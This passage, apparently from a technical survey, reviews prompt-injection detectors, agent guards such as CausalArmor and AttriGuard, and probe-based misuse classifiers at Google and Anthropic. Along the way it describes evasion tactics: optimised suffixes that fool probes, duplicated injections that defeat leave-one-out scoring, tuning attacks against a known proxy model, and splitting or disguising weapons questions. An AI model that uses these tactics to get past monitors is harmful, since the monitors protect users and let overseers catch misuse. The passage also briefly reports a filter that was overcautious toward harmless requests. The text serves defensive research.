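PIShield learned to separate clean text from text containing an injection, whether or not the model obeyed the injection. Attention Tracker measures where the model draws information from as it begins its reply. A model must use information from an injected instruction to obey it, so a large shift in attention is plausibly more closely related to the injection's influence on the reply than PIShield's signal is.

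A model can also recognize an injection without refusing to follow it. Gupta and Tembey cite results from Dong and colleagues on 634 steps in which an agent running on Qwen3-8B had read an injection and the probe had flagged it. In 47% of those steps, the model explicitly identified the risk but took no defensive action.

Successful attacks may differ from failed ones in ways other than their influence. Gupta and Tembey note that wording, length, source and type of attack could all affect the scores. They also replaced some failed attacks with successful variants, made by adding a sentence that presents the injected instruction as authoritative. These variants make up 234 of the 569 successful attacks on Gemma (41%), so detectors may partly be responding to the added sentence. On Qwen they make up only 53 of 800, too few to explain why Attention Tracker does so much better on successful attacks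 there.

The adaptations may also have affected the ranking. PIShield received the whole prompt instead of the outside text alone. Gupta and Tembey fitted it on 680 pairs of clean and injected prompts, far fewer than the 20,000 texts in the original. They trained the exposure probe on multi-step agent tasks and then applied it to single prompts. J-lens used the first 20 tokens of the response, so this version could not block a response before it began.

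The study covers only two models of similar size and one prompt format, which separates the task from the outside text more clearly than many real prompts do. Gupta and Tembey also set no thresholds, so the AUROC of 0.949 doesn't establish how many successful attacks Attention Tracker would catch at a false positive rate of 1%.

### Predicting whether an attack will succeed

Qin, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *BASIS*, tested the same distinction by training two probes on the same attention ratios. For each head, they divided the attention on the instruction by the total attention on the instruction and the data. They trained one probe to detect whether an injection was present, and the other, using only attacks, to predict whether the model would obey the injection.

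The first probe detected injections with an AUROC of 1.000 on all six models. When Qin and colleagues used its score to predict which attacks would succeed, the AUROC was 0.707, compared with 0.953 for the second probe. On Qwen3-8B, the first probe relied on about ten heads per task, while the second typically used 100 to 300. An average over a few heads may therefore miss much of the information about whether an attack will succeed, which fits Jia and colleagues' criticism.

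BASIS rejects a prompt only if both probes exceed their thresholds. This matters when a model can ignore an injection and still complete the user's task. In a sentiment classification test, Qwen3-8B resisted all 500 attacks under each of the two most protective instructions, yet Attention Tracker flagged every one, while BASIS rejected at most 0.2%. With four weaker instructions, BASIS rejected 6% to 12% of the attacks that the model would have resisted, and 1% to 4% of all attacks got past it and succeeded.

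These results complicate Gupta and Tembey's reading of Attention Tracker, because a score that measured influence alone should not have flagged 500 attacks that had no effect. Qin and colleagues mostly used a few standard attack templates, while Gupta and Tembey hid attacks in varied documents. Perhaps a conspicuous injection draws attention in the chosen heads whether or not the model follows it. If so, a shift in attention would indicate influence only for some kinds of attack.

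BASIS is also vulnerable to an attacker who can see its scores. Qin and colleagues used a gradient-based search for attack suffixes that would lower the second probe's score. The share of attacks that succeeded and escaped detection rose from 0.6% to 24%.

### Length, position and dataset identity

A detector can score well on a benchmark by learning some incidental difference between the benchmark's attacks and its harmless prompts. In *When Benchmarks Lie*, Fomin (2026) trained probes to recognise malicious prompts using 18 public datasets. Most of the datasets were entirely malicious or entirely harmless, so a probe could often get the right answer by recognising which dataset a prompt came from. A separate classifier identified the source dataset with 96.6% accuracy from features extracted from the activations, which shows that this information was available.

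The usual test puts prompts from the same datasets in both the training and test data. On Llama-3.1 8B, Fomin's probe had an AUROC of 0.996 in this test. When he held out one entire dataset at a time, the AUROC fell to 0.912. On three other models, the drop ranged from 8 to 16.5 percentage points. With the dataset for one set of attacks on agents held out, the probe on Llama-3.1 8B caught 98.9% of those attacks, while the probe on Qwen-3.5-2B caught none.

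Fomin does not claim that dataset identity causes the drop. Removing 14 features that seemed to depend on particular datasets changed the AUROC by only 0.1 percentage points, because other features made up for the loss. The drop may also occur because new datasets contain unfamiliar attacks.

In *When AUC 0.998 Is Not Enough*, Li, Fan and Zhuang (2026) changed the content of an attack while keeping its appearance, to test what a probe had learned. They used Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a model that reads images and text, on recorded web tasks. In one set of attacks, a banner on the screenshot contained the malicious instruction. A probe separated these screenshots from clean ones with an AUROC of 0.998.

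They then replaced the instruction with gibberish of the same length, in the same place and font. The probe separated the gibberish banners from clean screenshots equally well (AUROC again 0.998), but it could not tell them from the malicious banners (0.489). It was somewhat better at telling malicious banners from banners with harmless instructions (0.718), so it may have picked up some of the instructions' meaning. This is uncertain because the test set had only 20 task recordings and there were only five harmless instructions.

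Li and colleagues also hid attacks in the text of web pages and in the output of tools. The probe's AUROC was 0.705 on the web pages and 0.771 on the tool outputs. A simple classifier reached 1.000 on both using four numbers: the position of the step in the task, the total number of steps, the length of the prompt, and how much longer the prompt was than its clean version. The last number is zero for every clean prompt and positive for every attack, so the perfect score follows from how they built the test. A real service would have no clean version to compare with. This doesn't show that the probe relied on length, since it did much worse than the classifier, but a detector could have passed this test without any information about what the injected text said.

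## CausalArmor: removing parts of the input before an agent acts

*CausalArmor* (Kim, Parmar and colleagues, 2026) uses leave-one-out instead of attention or activations to guard agents. Agents are language models that act by calling tools such as a mailbox, a search engine or a bank's payment system.

Agents read web pages, emails and files that strangers may have written. One defence is to have another language model clean all of this text first. This slows down every request, even though most contain no attack, and it can delete information the agent needs. CausalArmor, published in February 2026, runs its check only when the agent proposes a privileged action, one with serious or irreversible effects, such as sending a message or transferring money. It does not check searching or reading.

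### The score

When the agent proposes an action Y, its context C contains the user's request, trusted material such as the developer's instructions, and the results of earlier tool calls. Kim and colleagues treat each tool result as one untrusted passage. They score the request and every passage by leave-one-out:

Δ(X) = [log P(Y | C) − log P(Y | C without X)] / |Y|

Here X is the part removed and |Y| is the number of tokens in the action. A high score means that the action becomes much less likely without X. CausalArmor flags a passage S if

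Δ(S) > Δ(U) − τ

where U is the user's request and τ is a margin that the operator sets. At the default, τ = 0, it flags any passage that supports the action more than the request does.

Suppose an agent has read a file and now proposes a payment, written in 20 tokens. The table gives made-up log-probabilities for two situations.

| Origin of the payment | Full context | Without the request | Without the file | Request's score | File's score |
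|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction hidden in the file | −4 | −6 | −34 | 0.1 | 1.5 |
| User's request | −4 | −28 | −10 | 1.2 | 0.3 |

CausalArmor flags the file only in the first situation. With τ = 1, it would flag the file in both, because 0.3 is more than 1.2 − 1. Dividing the scores by the action's length makes no difference at τ = 0, since both scores have the same divisor. At other values of τ, it keeps the margin from having less effect when the action is long.

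Companies that sell access to large models often don't let customers compute these probabilities, and running a large model once per passage would take a lot of compute. CausalArmor therefore uses a smaller open model, Gemma 3 12B, as a proxy to score all versions of the context in one batch. In support, Kim and colleagues cite AttriBoT, a set of techniques Liu, Kandpal and Raffel published in 2024 for approximating leave-one-out scores with less compute. In that work, scores from models that differed tenfold in size had a correlation of 0.94. In Kim and colleagues' own tests with Gemini 3 Pro as the agent, proxies with more than 8 billion parameters caught most attacks, and those with more than 12 billion caught nearly all.

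Strictly speaking, the scores measure how the text affects the proxy, not the agent. Attackers who know which proxy a company uses can also run their own copy and adjust an attack until it passes the screening, so Kim and colleagues advise operators to keep the choice secret or change it from time to time.

### Cleaning the passage and the agent's reasoning

If CausalArmor flags a passage, Gemini 2.5 Flash rewrites it. The model receives the user's request and the proposed tool, and its task is to remove instructions while keeping facts relevant to the request.

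Cleaning the passage may come too late, because the agent may already have copied the attacker's claim into its reasoning. In one example, a user asks a banking agent to follow the instructions in a notice from the landlord. The notice announces a rent increase of 100, but it also contains a fake message that the file is in "preview mode" and that a payment is needed to unlock it. Even after the fake message is removed from the file, the agent's reasoning still mentions the preview mode, and the agent sends the money. CausalArmor therefore also replaces all of the agent's reasoning after the flagged passage with a placeholder. With this step, the agent plans again and turns to the scheduled rent payment. Averaged over all models and attacks, the step reduced the attack success rate from 1.75% to 0.29%.

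The agent then proposes a new action from the cleaned context. In the published algorithm, it executes this action without a second check.

### Results on AgentDojo and DoomArena

AgentDojo is a benchmark of simulated banking, travel, Slack and office tasks, with 629 injection cases. Its standard attack is a message made to look as if it came from the user. In DoomArena, the agent serves retail customers while an attacker model reads the conversation and rewrites the product catalogue to suit it. Kim and colleagues ran 115 DoomArena tasks with five random seeds.

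In the table, utility and latency are both for runs without an attack. Utility is the share of tasks the agent completes, and latency is relative to the same agent without a defence.

| Agent and benchmark | Attack success, undefended | Attack success, CausalArmor | Utility, undefended | Utility, CausalArmor | Latency |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, AgentDojo | 32.47% | 0.62% | 53.61% | 56.26% | 1.30 |
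| Claude Sonnet 4, AgentDojo | 2.32% | 0.00% | 89.44% | 82.47% | 1.27 |
| Gemini 3 Pro, AgentDojo | 5.06% | 0.11% | 92.78% | 86.60% | 1.22 |
| Gemini 3 Pro, DoomArena | 88.87% | 3.65% | 73.57% | 70.96% | 1.38 |

On AgentDojo, the two stronger agents resisted most attacks without a defense, and CausalArmor lowered their utility by six or seven percentage points. PromptArmor, which has a language model remove injected instructions from every tool result, also reduced attack success on Gemini 3 Pro to 0.11%, but it lowered utility more, to 77.32%, and raised latency to 1.78.

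DoomArena is a harder test, since nearly nine in ten attacks worked on the undefended agent. PiGuard, a trained classifier, had an attack success rate of 5.57%, close to CausalArmor's 3.65%, but its utility was only 55.13%. Kim and colleagues did not report how many tasks the agent completed under attack. They expected this figure to approach zero for every defence, because the attacker can delete information that the task requires. CausalArmor stopped most of the harmful actions, but the customers' tasks would mostly have failed anyway. The attacker adapted to the conversation but not to CausalArmor's scores, so the 3.65% does not measure how well CausalArmor would do against an attack optimised to keep a passage's score low.

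### The two assumptions behind the risk bound

Kim and colleagues also derive an upper bound on the probability that an attack succeeds. It depends on two assumptions about the context after cleaning:

- If the cleaned passages were removed entirely, the agent would prefer the action the user wants to every malicious action, by at least β in log-probability.
- The cleaned passages themselves support the user's action more than any malicious one, by at least γ.

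An action's log-probability is its value without the cleaned passages plus whatever those passages add. The user's action therefore leads every malicious action by at least β + γ. Since no probability exceeds 1, each malicious action has a probability of at most exp(−(β + γ)). Adding this up over M possible malicious actions and T steps gives

P(attack succeeds) ≤ T × M × exp(−(β + γ))

With ten steps, five malicious actions and β + γ = 10, the bound is about 0.002. With β + γ = 3, it is about 2.5, which doesn't limit the probability because probabilities can't exceed 1.

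The bound depends heavily on the second assumption, which amounts to saying that the cleaning succeeded. If the detector misses an injection, it cleans nothing, the difference in support is zero, and the bound doesn't apply. Kim and colleagues offer indirect evidence for both assumptions. Capable agents usually do what the user wants when there is no attack, and the scores of injected passages fell sharply after cleaning. They did not estimate γ for each malicious action, so the bound explains why the method could work but does not certify any particular system.

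### Repeated instructions

Leave-one-out can miss a malicious instruction that appears more than once, and an attacker can plant copies. Suppose two tool results contain the same instruction to send money. Removing either leaves the other in place, so the log-probability might fall only from −4 to −5. Each copy would then score 0.05, below the request's 0.1 in the first row of the example, and CausalArmor would flag neither.

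Kim and colleagues discuss a related problem, in which the attacker spreads an instruction over several passages. They found that attacks in AgentDojo still depended on one decisive passage at the moment of the privileged action. They accept that a better attacker might avoid this, and suggest scoring groups of passages. Their finding about AgentDojo doesn't help against copies of the same instruction, because each copy is enough on its own.

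*ActGuard* (Wang, Gu and colleagues, September 2026), a follow-up, merges nearly identical passages before scoring them. It also changes what the score measures. At every step, the agent predicts one to three tools it might use next. If it then proposes a tool not on this list, ActGuard removes each suspect passage in turn and measures how far the proposed tool's lead over the expected one shrinks. A passage scores high if it diverts the agent from the expected tool to the proposed one, and low if it makes both more likely.

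An attacker may also change only the recipient of a payment, without changing which tool the agent calls. ActGuard therefore searches earlier tool results for text that resembles the action's arguments. A language model then processes the suspect passages with the user's request and selects which passages to mask. The new action after masking goes through the same check.

Wang, Gu and colleagues tested ActGuard on AgentDyn, a benchmark with longer tasks in which some outside instructions are legitimate. ActGuard reduced attack success from 51.1% to 2.1% and raised the share of user tasks completed under attack from 35.4% to 47.5%. The time per task rose from 54 to 106 seconds. Repeating the malicious text many times did not make attacks more successful, but it used up the agent's permitted attempts and left more tasks unfinished. On one of the benchmark's three groups of tasks, dropping the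 search for arguments raised attack success from 3.0% to 24.5%, so a guard that checks only the choice of tool would miss many attacks.

### AttriGuard: weakening the text instead of removing it

Removing a tool result removes its facts along with any instructions, and an agent may need those facts to act. *AttriGuard* (He, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) therefore keeps the text but tries to prevent it from directing the agent. The guard checks whether the agent would still make the same tool call if it could use outside text only as information.

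A language model rewrites each tool result in up to three ways. It turns code-like structures into plain sentences, changes "you should send the report" into a statement that the text says the report should be sent, and weakens claims that one step is necessary for another. By default, it uses only the first two. AttriGuard then reruns the agent on the rewritten results, keeping its earlier actions unchanged so that small differences in planning don't build up.

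He and colleagues would ideally measure log P(call | original text) − log P(call | weakened text), which is CausalArmor's score with rewriting in place of removal. Since commercial models often don't expose their probabilities, AttriGuard checks only whether the agent makes the same call again with the weakened text. It allows an identical call and blocks a call to a tool that the second run did not use. If the tool is the same but the arguments differ, a language model judges whether the call still fits the user's task. The agent continues to work with the original text. When He and colleagues had it act on the rewritten text alone, it completed 62% of harmless tasks instead of 71%.

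On AgentDojo, AttriGuard stopped every attack of four standard kinds on both Gemini 2.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B. Without it, an average of 17% of these attacks succeeded on Gemini and 15% on Llama. With AttriGuard, the share of harmless tasks completed rose from 58% to 67% on Gemini and fell from 60% to 54% on Llama. Running the agent twice and rewriting the text increased the average task time from 11 to 32 seconds on Gemini and from 14 to 41 seconds on Llama.

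He and colleagues also tested an attacker that knew the defence, saw which calls it blocked, and could try 200 versions of each attack. Against AttriGuard, the attacker succeeded in 4 of 61 cases on Gemini and 6 of 61 on Llama, compared with 18 and 25 against PromptArmor. Every successful attack on AttriGuard aimed to make the agent visit a certain website. The attacker only had to mention that more information was available there, and the agent treated the visit as part of its task.

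He and colleagues had already removed attacks that use no tools from the benchmark, along with tasks in which the user lets outside text decide everything. If someone asks an agent to complete the to-do list in a file, an attacker who can edit the file only needs to add an item. No test of influence can detect this attack, because the user asked for the file to have that influence.

### A payment to Alice

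Users also delegate in smaller ways. Someone may ask an agent to send money to Alice without giving her account number, so the agent looks it up with a banking tool. The user chose the recipient, but the tool's answer must still influence the payment. In *Influence Is Not Authority* (August 2026), Ahad, Hossain and colleagues tested whether guards can tell this kind of influence from an attack.

Ahad and colleagues built 24 cases in which an agent sent money, sent an email, added someone to a calendar event or added someone to Slack. In one version of each case, the user's request contained the necessary detail, such as the account number. In another, a legitimate tool result supplied it. The action, its effect and the user's permission stayed the same. Kim and colleagues had not released the relevant code, so Ahad and colleagues reconstructed CausalArmor's signal from the published formulas.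 The score was the request's support minus the untrusted text's support, so a lower score suggested an attack more strongly.

Moving the detail into the tool result lowered the score in all 24 cases, with either Llama 3.3 70B or Gemma 3 12B as the scoring model. The score fell by an average of 1.18 with Llama and 1.01 with Gemma. A measure of influence should behave this way, because the agent now depends on the tool for something it previously got from the user.

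For comparison, Ahad and colleagues scored unauthorised versions of the actions, such as a payment to Mallory instead of Alice. These scored worse on average than the authorised actions that relied on a tool, by 0.53 with Llama and 0.46 with Gemma, so the signal contains information about attacks. But the harmless change of source moved the score more on average than the change of recipient did.

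A single threshold consequently works badly on these cases:

| Scorer and threshold | Authorised actions flagged | Unauthorised actions flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Llama, τ = 0 | 62.5% | 75.0% |
| Llama, no harmless case flagged | 0% | 25.0% |
| Gemma, τ = 0 | 72.9% | 91.7% |
| Gemma, no harmless case flagged | 0% | 37.5% |

Ahad and colleagues found the thresholds with no false alarms by searching the same cases, which if anything makes the thresholds look better than they are. On the other hand, they wrote the unauthorised actions themselves and had the models score them, whereas CausalArmor scores actions that an agent has proposed. They also chose the cases to isolate the effect of moving one detail, so these percentages don't estimate error rates in real use.

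The reconstruction is another reason for caution. In a check on AgentDojo with Gemini 2.5 Flash, it let 3.4% of attacks succeed, while Kim and colleagues reported about 0.4% to 0.6% for the same agent. A false alarm in CausalArmor also triggers a cleaning step rather than blocking the payment to Alice, and that step is supposed to keep relevant facts such as the account number. The main drawback of false alarms may be delay. The reconstruction raised an alarm on 18 of 26 harmless decisions, and cleaning took about 2.4 seconds each time.

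### What AttriGuard did in live runs

Ahad and colleagues also ran AttriGuard on the 24 cases, with 240 trials each for authorised and unauthorised actions. It blocked 47% of the authorised actions and 36% of the unauthorised ones, a difference small enough to be due to chance. The language model that judges doubtful calls performed fairly well, rejecting 85% of the unauthorised calls it received and 66% of the authorised ones. But AttriGuard let 138 of the 240 unauthorised calls through without sending them to that model, because the second run had produced an identical call.

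The results were better when agents carried out whole tasks. Ahad and colleagues chose 14 ordinary tasks and ran each five times per condition. When outside text contradicted the user, the unauthorised outcome occurred in 17 of 70 runs without AttriGuard (24.3%) and in 2 of 70 with it (2.9%). They had expected AttriGuard to reduce authorised outcomes more when the text contradicted the user than when it agreed, but found the opposite. With contradictory text, the agent did what the user had authorised in 47 of 70 runs with AttriGuard and 38 of 70 without it, though this difference could be due to chance.

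When AttriGuard blocked an unauthorised action, the agent went on to do the right thing in 12 of 13 cases, but the agent failed to achieve the user's goal in all nine cases where AttriGuard blocked an authorised action.

The runs also exposed a fault in the tested version of AttriGuard. After certain blocks, the next set of tool calls skipped the check. This happened to 18 of 168 privileged calls. Two of those 18 had the unauthorised effect, and they may account for both attacks that succeeded with the guard on. A small patch restored the check.

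A guard can also read the influential text and apply rules to it. Ahad and colleagues tested AgentWatcher, a monitor that works this way. When the outside text agreed with the user, AgentWatcher flagged 21 of 24 unauthorised actions and only 4 of 24 authorised ones. When the text contradicted the user, it flagged all 48 actions, including the payments the user had asked for. A contradiction is a good reason to suspect the text, but it doesn't cancel the user's permission, so a guard has to check that permission separately.

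### Finding the guilty passage after an attack

The difference between influence and authority matters less after an attack, because an investigator who already knows that an answer was wrong or a payment was fraudulent needs to find the text that caused it. Speed also matters less, so researchers can use methods that would be too slow for screening.

Leave-one-out works poorly here too, because removing one of two duplicate passages changes little. ContextCite (Cohen-Wang et al., 2024) instead applies LIME's approach to the passages of a prompt. It removes many passages at once and fits a weight to each, using a procedure that pushes most weights to zero. The passages with the largest weights are the ones suspected of influencing the output.

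*TracLLM* (Wang, Zou and colleagues, 2025) reduces computation by scoring passages in groups. To find the five passages most responsible for an answer among 200, it could start with eight groups of 25, score each group, keep the best five and split each of those in half. It would reach single passages after at most six rounds, scoring at most ten groups in each. The scores come from several methods, including a variant of Shapley values that averages only the largest contributions. This variant helps when an answer needs two passages together, such as "Alice is taller than Bob" and "Bob is taller than Charlie". Each passage adds little without the other, so averaging all of its contributions would understate its effect.

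Wang, Zou and colleagues compared these methods on Llama 3.1 8B. They inserted the same malicious instruction in five random places in documents from the MuSiQue dataset, which averaged about 11,000 words, and divided the text into 100-word passages. For HotpotQA, they planted five false texts per question in a database, and the model received 50 texts from it. The table gives each method's precision and recall in finding the malicious passages.

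| Method | Precision / recall, MuSiQue | Seconds | Precision / recall, HotpotQA | Seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out | 0.17 / 0.13 | 192 | 0.27 / 0.27 | 27 |
| Each passage alone | 0.94 / 0.77 | 4 | 0.77 / 0.77 | 2 |
| ContextCite | 0.72 / 0.60 | 411 | 0.74 / 0.74 | 170 |
| TracLLM | 0.94 / 0.77 | 404 | 0.80 / 0.80 | 135 |

ContextCite's times depend on the number of random selections, which Wang, Zou and colleagues raised from the usual 64 to 500 so that the method would need a similar amount of computation to TracLLM.

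The most surprising result in the table is for the method in the second row, which gives the model one passage at a time and measures how likely it is to produce the bad answer from that passage alone. On MuSiQue, this did as well as TracLLM in about a hundredth of the time. It worked because every inserted instruction was enough by itself to cause the answer. It would fail on an attack that needs two passages, such as one that states Bob's favourite phrase and another that orders the model to output Bob's favourite phrase. Investigators could reasonably try the faster method first and turn to TracLLM if no single passage explains the output.

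Asking the model to name its own sources was far less reliable, with a precision of 0.22 on MuSiQue. An attacker can also inject an instruction to cite the wrong text.

Much of the same team later developed a faster method, *AttnTrace* (Wang, Geng and colleagues, 2025), which scores a passage by the attention it receives from the tokens of the answer. AttnTrace averages only the highest attention weights, because only a few of a passage's tokens receive attention that reflects its importance, and a simple average over the whole passage works poorly. Duplicates are a problem here too, since several malicious passages split the attention between them. AttnTrace therefore repeats the calculation on random subsets of the passages, so that fewer compete for attention, and averages the results.

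On HotpotQA, AttnTrace reached a precision and recall of 0.95 in about 10 seconds, compared with 0.80 in more than 100 seconds for TracLLM. AttnTrace needs a model whose attention weights are visible. If a commercial model produced the answer, Wang, Geng and colleagues propose using an open model as a proxy, much as CausalArmor does. They also found that AttnTrace can improve Attention Tracker on long documents by picking out the most influential passages, so that Attention Tracker checks only those for an injection.

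When an agent takes many steps, an investigator may want to know where it went wrong as well as which text misled it. *Causal Agent Replay* (2026) describes a customer-service agent that reads an injected order to give a full refund, looks up the purchase, decides to refund it, issues the refund and confirms it. The step that issued the refund only carried out the decision made in the step before. When language models read such transcripts and guess the responsible step, their best accuracy is about 14% on the Who&When benchmark. *Causal Agent Replay* instead proposes changing one step at a time and observing whether the outcome changes.

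## Activation probes in Gemini and Claude

Google and Anthropic use probes, which are classifiers on a model's activations, as a first check on requests to Gemini and Claude. Probes take much less computation than CausalArmor and AttriGuard, which run a model again, sometimes many times, to find the text behind an action. A probe does not by itself identify which part of the input had which effect, although the work on Concept Influence derives a link between probes and influence functions. Because probes set the standard for other screens, a gradient or leave-one-out method is worth its extra computation only if it catches attacks that a probe would miss or finds the text to remove.

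### A weighted sum of activations

One of the simplest designs is the mean-pooled linear probe. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, define its score for a prompt of n tokens as

f = (1/n) × (w·x₁ + w·x₂ + … + w·xₙ)

Here xⱼ is the activation of token j at a middle layer of the model, and w is a vector of the same length, fitted on labelled prompts. The probe adds a constant, converts the result to a number between 0 and 1, and flags the prompt if that number exceeds a threshold.

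The formula gives every token a score, w·xⱼ, but these scores don't reliably attribute the probe's output to particular input tokens. Attention has already mixed information from earlier tokens into xⱼ, so a high score may come from a phrase much earlier in the prompt. The scores also explain only the probe's output, not the model's reply.

The probe adds almost no computation because the model already has to compute the activations to answer the prompt. The probe itself needs only one multiplication and one addition for each number in an activation. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei et al., 2026) estimates that even a probe reading every layer of Gemma 3 27B takes about 377,000 operations per token. A separate classifier the size of Gemma 3 4B takes about 8 billion, or 21,000 times as many.

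This saving comes with lower accuracy. McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*, trained probes on Llama-3.3-70B to recognise conversations in which a bad answer could do serious harm, such as requests for medical advice. At a false positive rate of 1%, their best probe caught 43% of these conversations and the best language-model monitor caught 55%. They concluded that neither was good enough to use alone where false alarms affect users directly, but that a probe could serve as a first filter.

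### A short harmful passage in a long prompt

Kramár and colleagues at Google DeepMind built probes to detect requests for help with cyberattacks in prompts to Gemini 2.5 Flash. These requests are hard to identify because attackers and defenders ask similar questions. The researchers trained the probes mostly on short prompts, but Gemini accepts about a million tokens. To test the probes on long prompts, they placed a harmful request before, after or inside a large body of harmless code.

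Averaging fails badly when a short harmful request is part of a long prompt. Suppose w·xⱼ is 5 for each token of a 50-token harmful request and −1 for every other token. The average is 2 in a 100-token prompt but −0.97 in a 10,000-token prompt, which is almost the same as the −1 for a harmless prompt.

Cunningham, Peng and colleagues at Anthropic had encountered this problem in 2025, in *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use*. They kept a moving average that gives equal weight to the current token and the previous average, and used its highest value as the score. In the example, that value is close to 5 at any length. The drawback of taking the maximum is that a very long harmless prompt has many chances to produce a stray high score.

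The probe that Kramár and colleagues selected computes a weighted average within every window of ten consecutive tokens, using weights learned in training, and takes the highest average. The table compares it with three other probes and with Gemini 2.5 Flash prompted to classify the text. The third probe scores each token with 20 vectors and adds up the highest score from each vector.

| Classifier | Long attacks missed | Long harmless prompts flagged | Short harmless prompts flagged | Known jailbreaks missed |
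|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, mean | 99.13% | 0.5% | 1.05% | 70.48% |
| Linear probe, moving average | 1.73% | 13.55% | 1.01% | 2.95% |
| Probe with 20 maxima | 0.0% | 82.14% | 1.12% | 7.61% |
| Selected probe | 3.03% | 1.23% | 0.7% | 2.41% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 6.06% | 0.7% | 0.3% | 8.74% |

Training directly on long prompts also worked but made training 22 times as expensive. Kramár and colleagues used AlphaEvolve, a system in which a language model repeatedly rewrites programs to improve them, to search about 2,500 probe designs. They kept two designs, both of which rely on maxima.

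Using the maximum score across tokens is not always the better choice. In McKenzie and colleagues' tests, probes that drew on all tokens did best overall, probably because the stakes of a conversation often depend on its whole context, whereas a request for malware can fit in one sentence.

Kramár and colleagues state that their techniques do not significantly reduce the success of adaptive attacks. They had Gemini 2.5 Pro wrap each harmful request in a story, and used another model to check that the responses were still harmful. The selected probe missed 42% of these attacks and Gemini 2.5 Flash missed 21%. They also tried letting the attacker revise its prompts after feedback, but this was not significantly more effective than the single rewrite.

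### Passing doubtful cases to a larger model

The selected probe takes less than a ten-thousandth as much compute as a language-model classifier, so it can screen every prompt and send only the uncertain ones to the larger model, an arrangement called a cascade. In Google DeepMind's version, a prompt passes if the probe's score is below a lower threshold and triggers an alarm if the score is above an upper one. Gemini 2.5 Flash classifies the prompts in between.

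With about 8% of cases going to Flash, the cascade had a lower error than either the probe or Flash alone, though the error bars are wide. The error measure counts a false alarm on ordinary traffic ten times as heavily as a missed attack, because attacks are rare and a developer wants to avoid blocking ordinary users.

Cunningham, Peng and colleagues give the cost of a two-stage system as

total cost = cost of stage 1 + f × cost of stage 2

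where f is the fraction of harmless prompts that reach the second stage. With a probe in front, the first term almost disappears.

They also found that a cascade of a probe and a larger model could outperform the larger model alone. They suggest this is because the two make different errors, so the probe can clear a harmless prompt that the larger model would have flagged. But they warn that this advantage on a fixed test may not hold against an attacker, because a prompt that makes the probe confident that it is harmless never reaches the larger model.

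### Constitutional Classifiers++

Anthropic's system guards against requests for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Anthropic trains the system's classifiers on synthetic examples based on a written "constitution" of permitted and restricted content. The previous generation checked the prompt and the reply separately, and attackers found ways around both checks. Some split a harmful question across functions in code and told the model to reassemble it. Others had the model call dangerous chemicals "food flavorings", so the reply seemed harmless when checked without the prompt.

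Cunningham, Wei and colleagues therefore classify the whole exchange while the model is writing, whereas the Gemini study covers only prompts. This makes the probe harder to train, because the label applies to the finished exchange but the probe has to give a score at every token. If a harmful and a harmless exchange share the same harmless opening, ordinary training would push the probe towards a 50% probability of harm throughout that opening.

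To avoid this, they weight the loss at each position by the exponential of the probe's score there. Low-scoring positions then count for little, so the probe is barely penalized for a low score before the harm appears but heavily penalized for a high score in a harmless exchange. They also average the scores over 16 tokens during training, so that any single token has less effect.

In the final system, a probe on Claude Sonnet 4.5 monitors every exchange. If its score passes a threshold, a classifier fine-tuned from the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 reads the exchange too, and the two results form an ensemble:

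final score = 0.55 × probe score + 0.45 × classifier score

In earlier tests, a probe and a classifier together stopped more jailbreaks than two classifiers did, apparently because their errors overlapped less.

The table compares four generations of the system, with compute shown relative to the oldest. A high-risk vulnerability is an attack that got answers to more than five of eight dangerous questions, each with at least half the detail an unguarded model would give.

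| System | Compute | Production traffic refused | High-risk vulnerabilities found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate prompt and reply classifiers | 100% | 0.073% | 13 in 695,000 attempts |
| One classifier for the exchange | 150% | 0.038% | 2 in 226,000 |
| Small classifier, then a larger one | 27.8% | 0.036% | 5 in 569,000 |
| Probe, then probe and classifier | 3.5% | 0.050% | 1 in 198,000 |

The last system uses over 40 times less compute than the single exchange classifier. The probe sends only about 5.5% of traffic to the second stage, which accounts for roughly an 18-fold reduction. Most of the rest comes from a newer second-stage classifier that uses about a third as much compute as the old one.

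Anthropic measured the 0.05% flag rate in a month-long shadow deployment, a trial on real traffic, from December 2025. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues contrast it with 0.38% for a prototype described in 2025. The table shows a smaller improvement over the previous generation, which refused 0.073%, and the cascade without a probe refused slightly less than the new system.

The evidence on robustness is encouraging but limited. Testers spent about 1,700 hours on the final system and found no attack that got the model to answer all eight questions with half the detail of an unguarded model. They found one high-risk vulnerability, compared with about two expected in the same number of attempts at the rate for the cascade without a probe, so the difference could easily be due to chance.

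### What a flag rate leaves out

A flag rate covers both harmful and harmless traffic, so it is not a false positive rate. Suppose the system flags 50 of 100,000 exchanges, a flag rate of 0.05%. If ten exchanges are harmful and it catches nine, the other 41 flags are false. The false positive rate is then about 0.041%, and only 18% of the flags are correct. If instead 100 exchanges are harmful and all 50 flags are correct, the false positive rate is zero, but the system has missed half the harmful exchanges.

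When harmful requests are rare, a low flag rate guarantees a low false positive rate on average, but not for every group of users. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues found that their probe flagged harmless scientific requests more often than the separate classifiers did, so biologists may get far more false alarms than the average user.

Developers can also choose to accept more false positives. *AI Safety at the Frontier* (2026) reports that Anthropic and Google DeepMind both now use cascades that start with a probe. According to *Section 3*, an outside summary of part of the system card for Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic also uses probes to monitor that model for cyber misuse. For Claude Fable 5, released publicly in June 2026, Anthropic describes a deliberate "safety margin" in its cyber classifiers but doesn't specify whether they are probes. The classifiers allow only requests that look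 very clearly safe, so they block a large fraction of low-risk security work and some entirely harmless requests. Fable's filters were strict outside cybersecurity too. In Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen*, the writer describes asking "What is protein?" and being moved to a less capable model. The question later received a normal answer.

Anthropic has since added another inexpensive monitor that is not a probe. After replying, Claude writes a short assessment of whether the conversation involved harmful activity. Business Today's *Anthropic explains how Claude flags conversations that may involve harmful activity* gives a false positive rate of 1% on Fable 5. The assessment identified 78% of the conversations that a more expensive classifier had flagged, and 94% of the high-priority ones. The last two figures measure agreement with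 that classifier, which may itself miss attacks. The assessments only mark conversations for review, so a 1% false positive rate does less damage than it would in a system that blocks requests.

### Turning scores into alarms for agents

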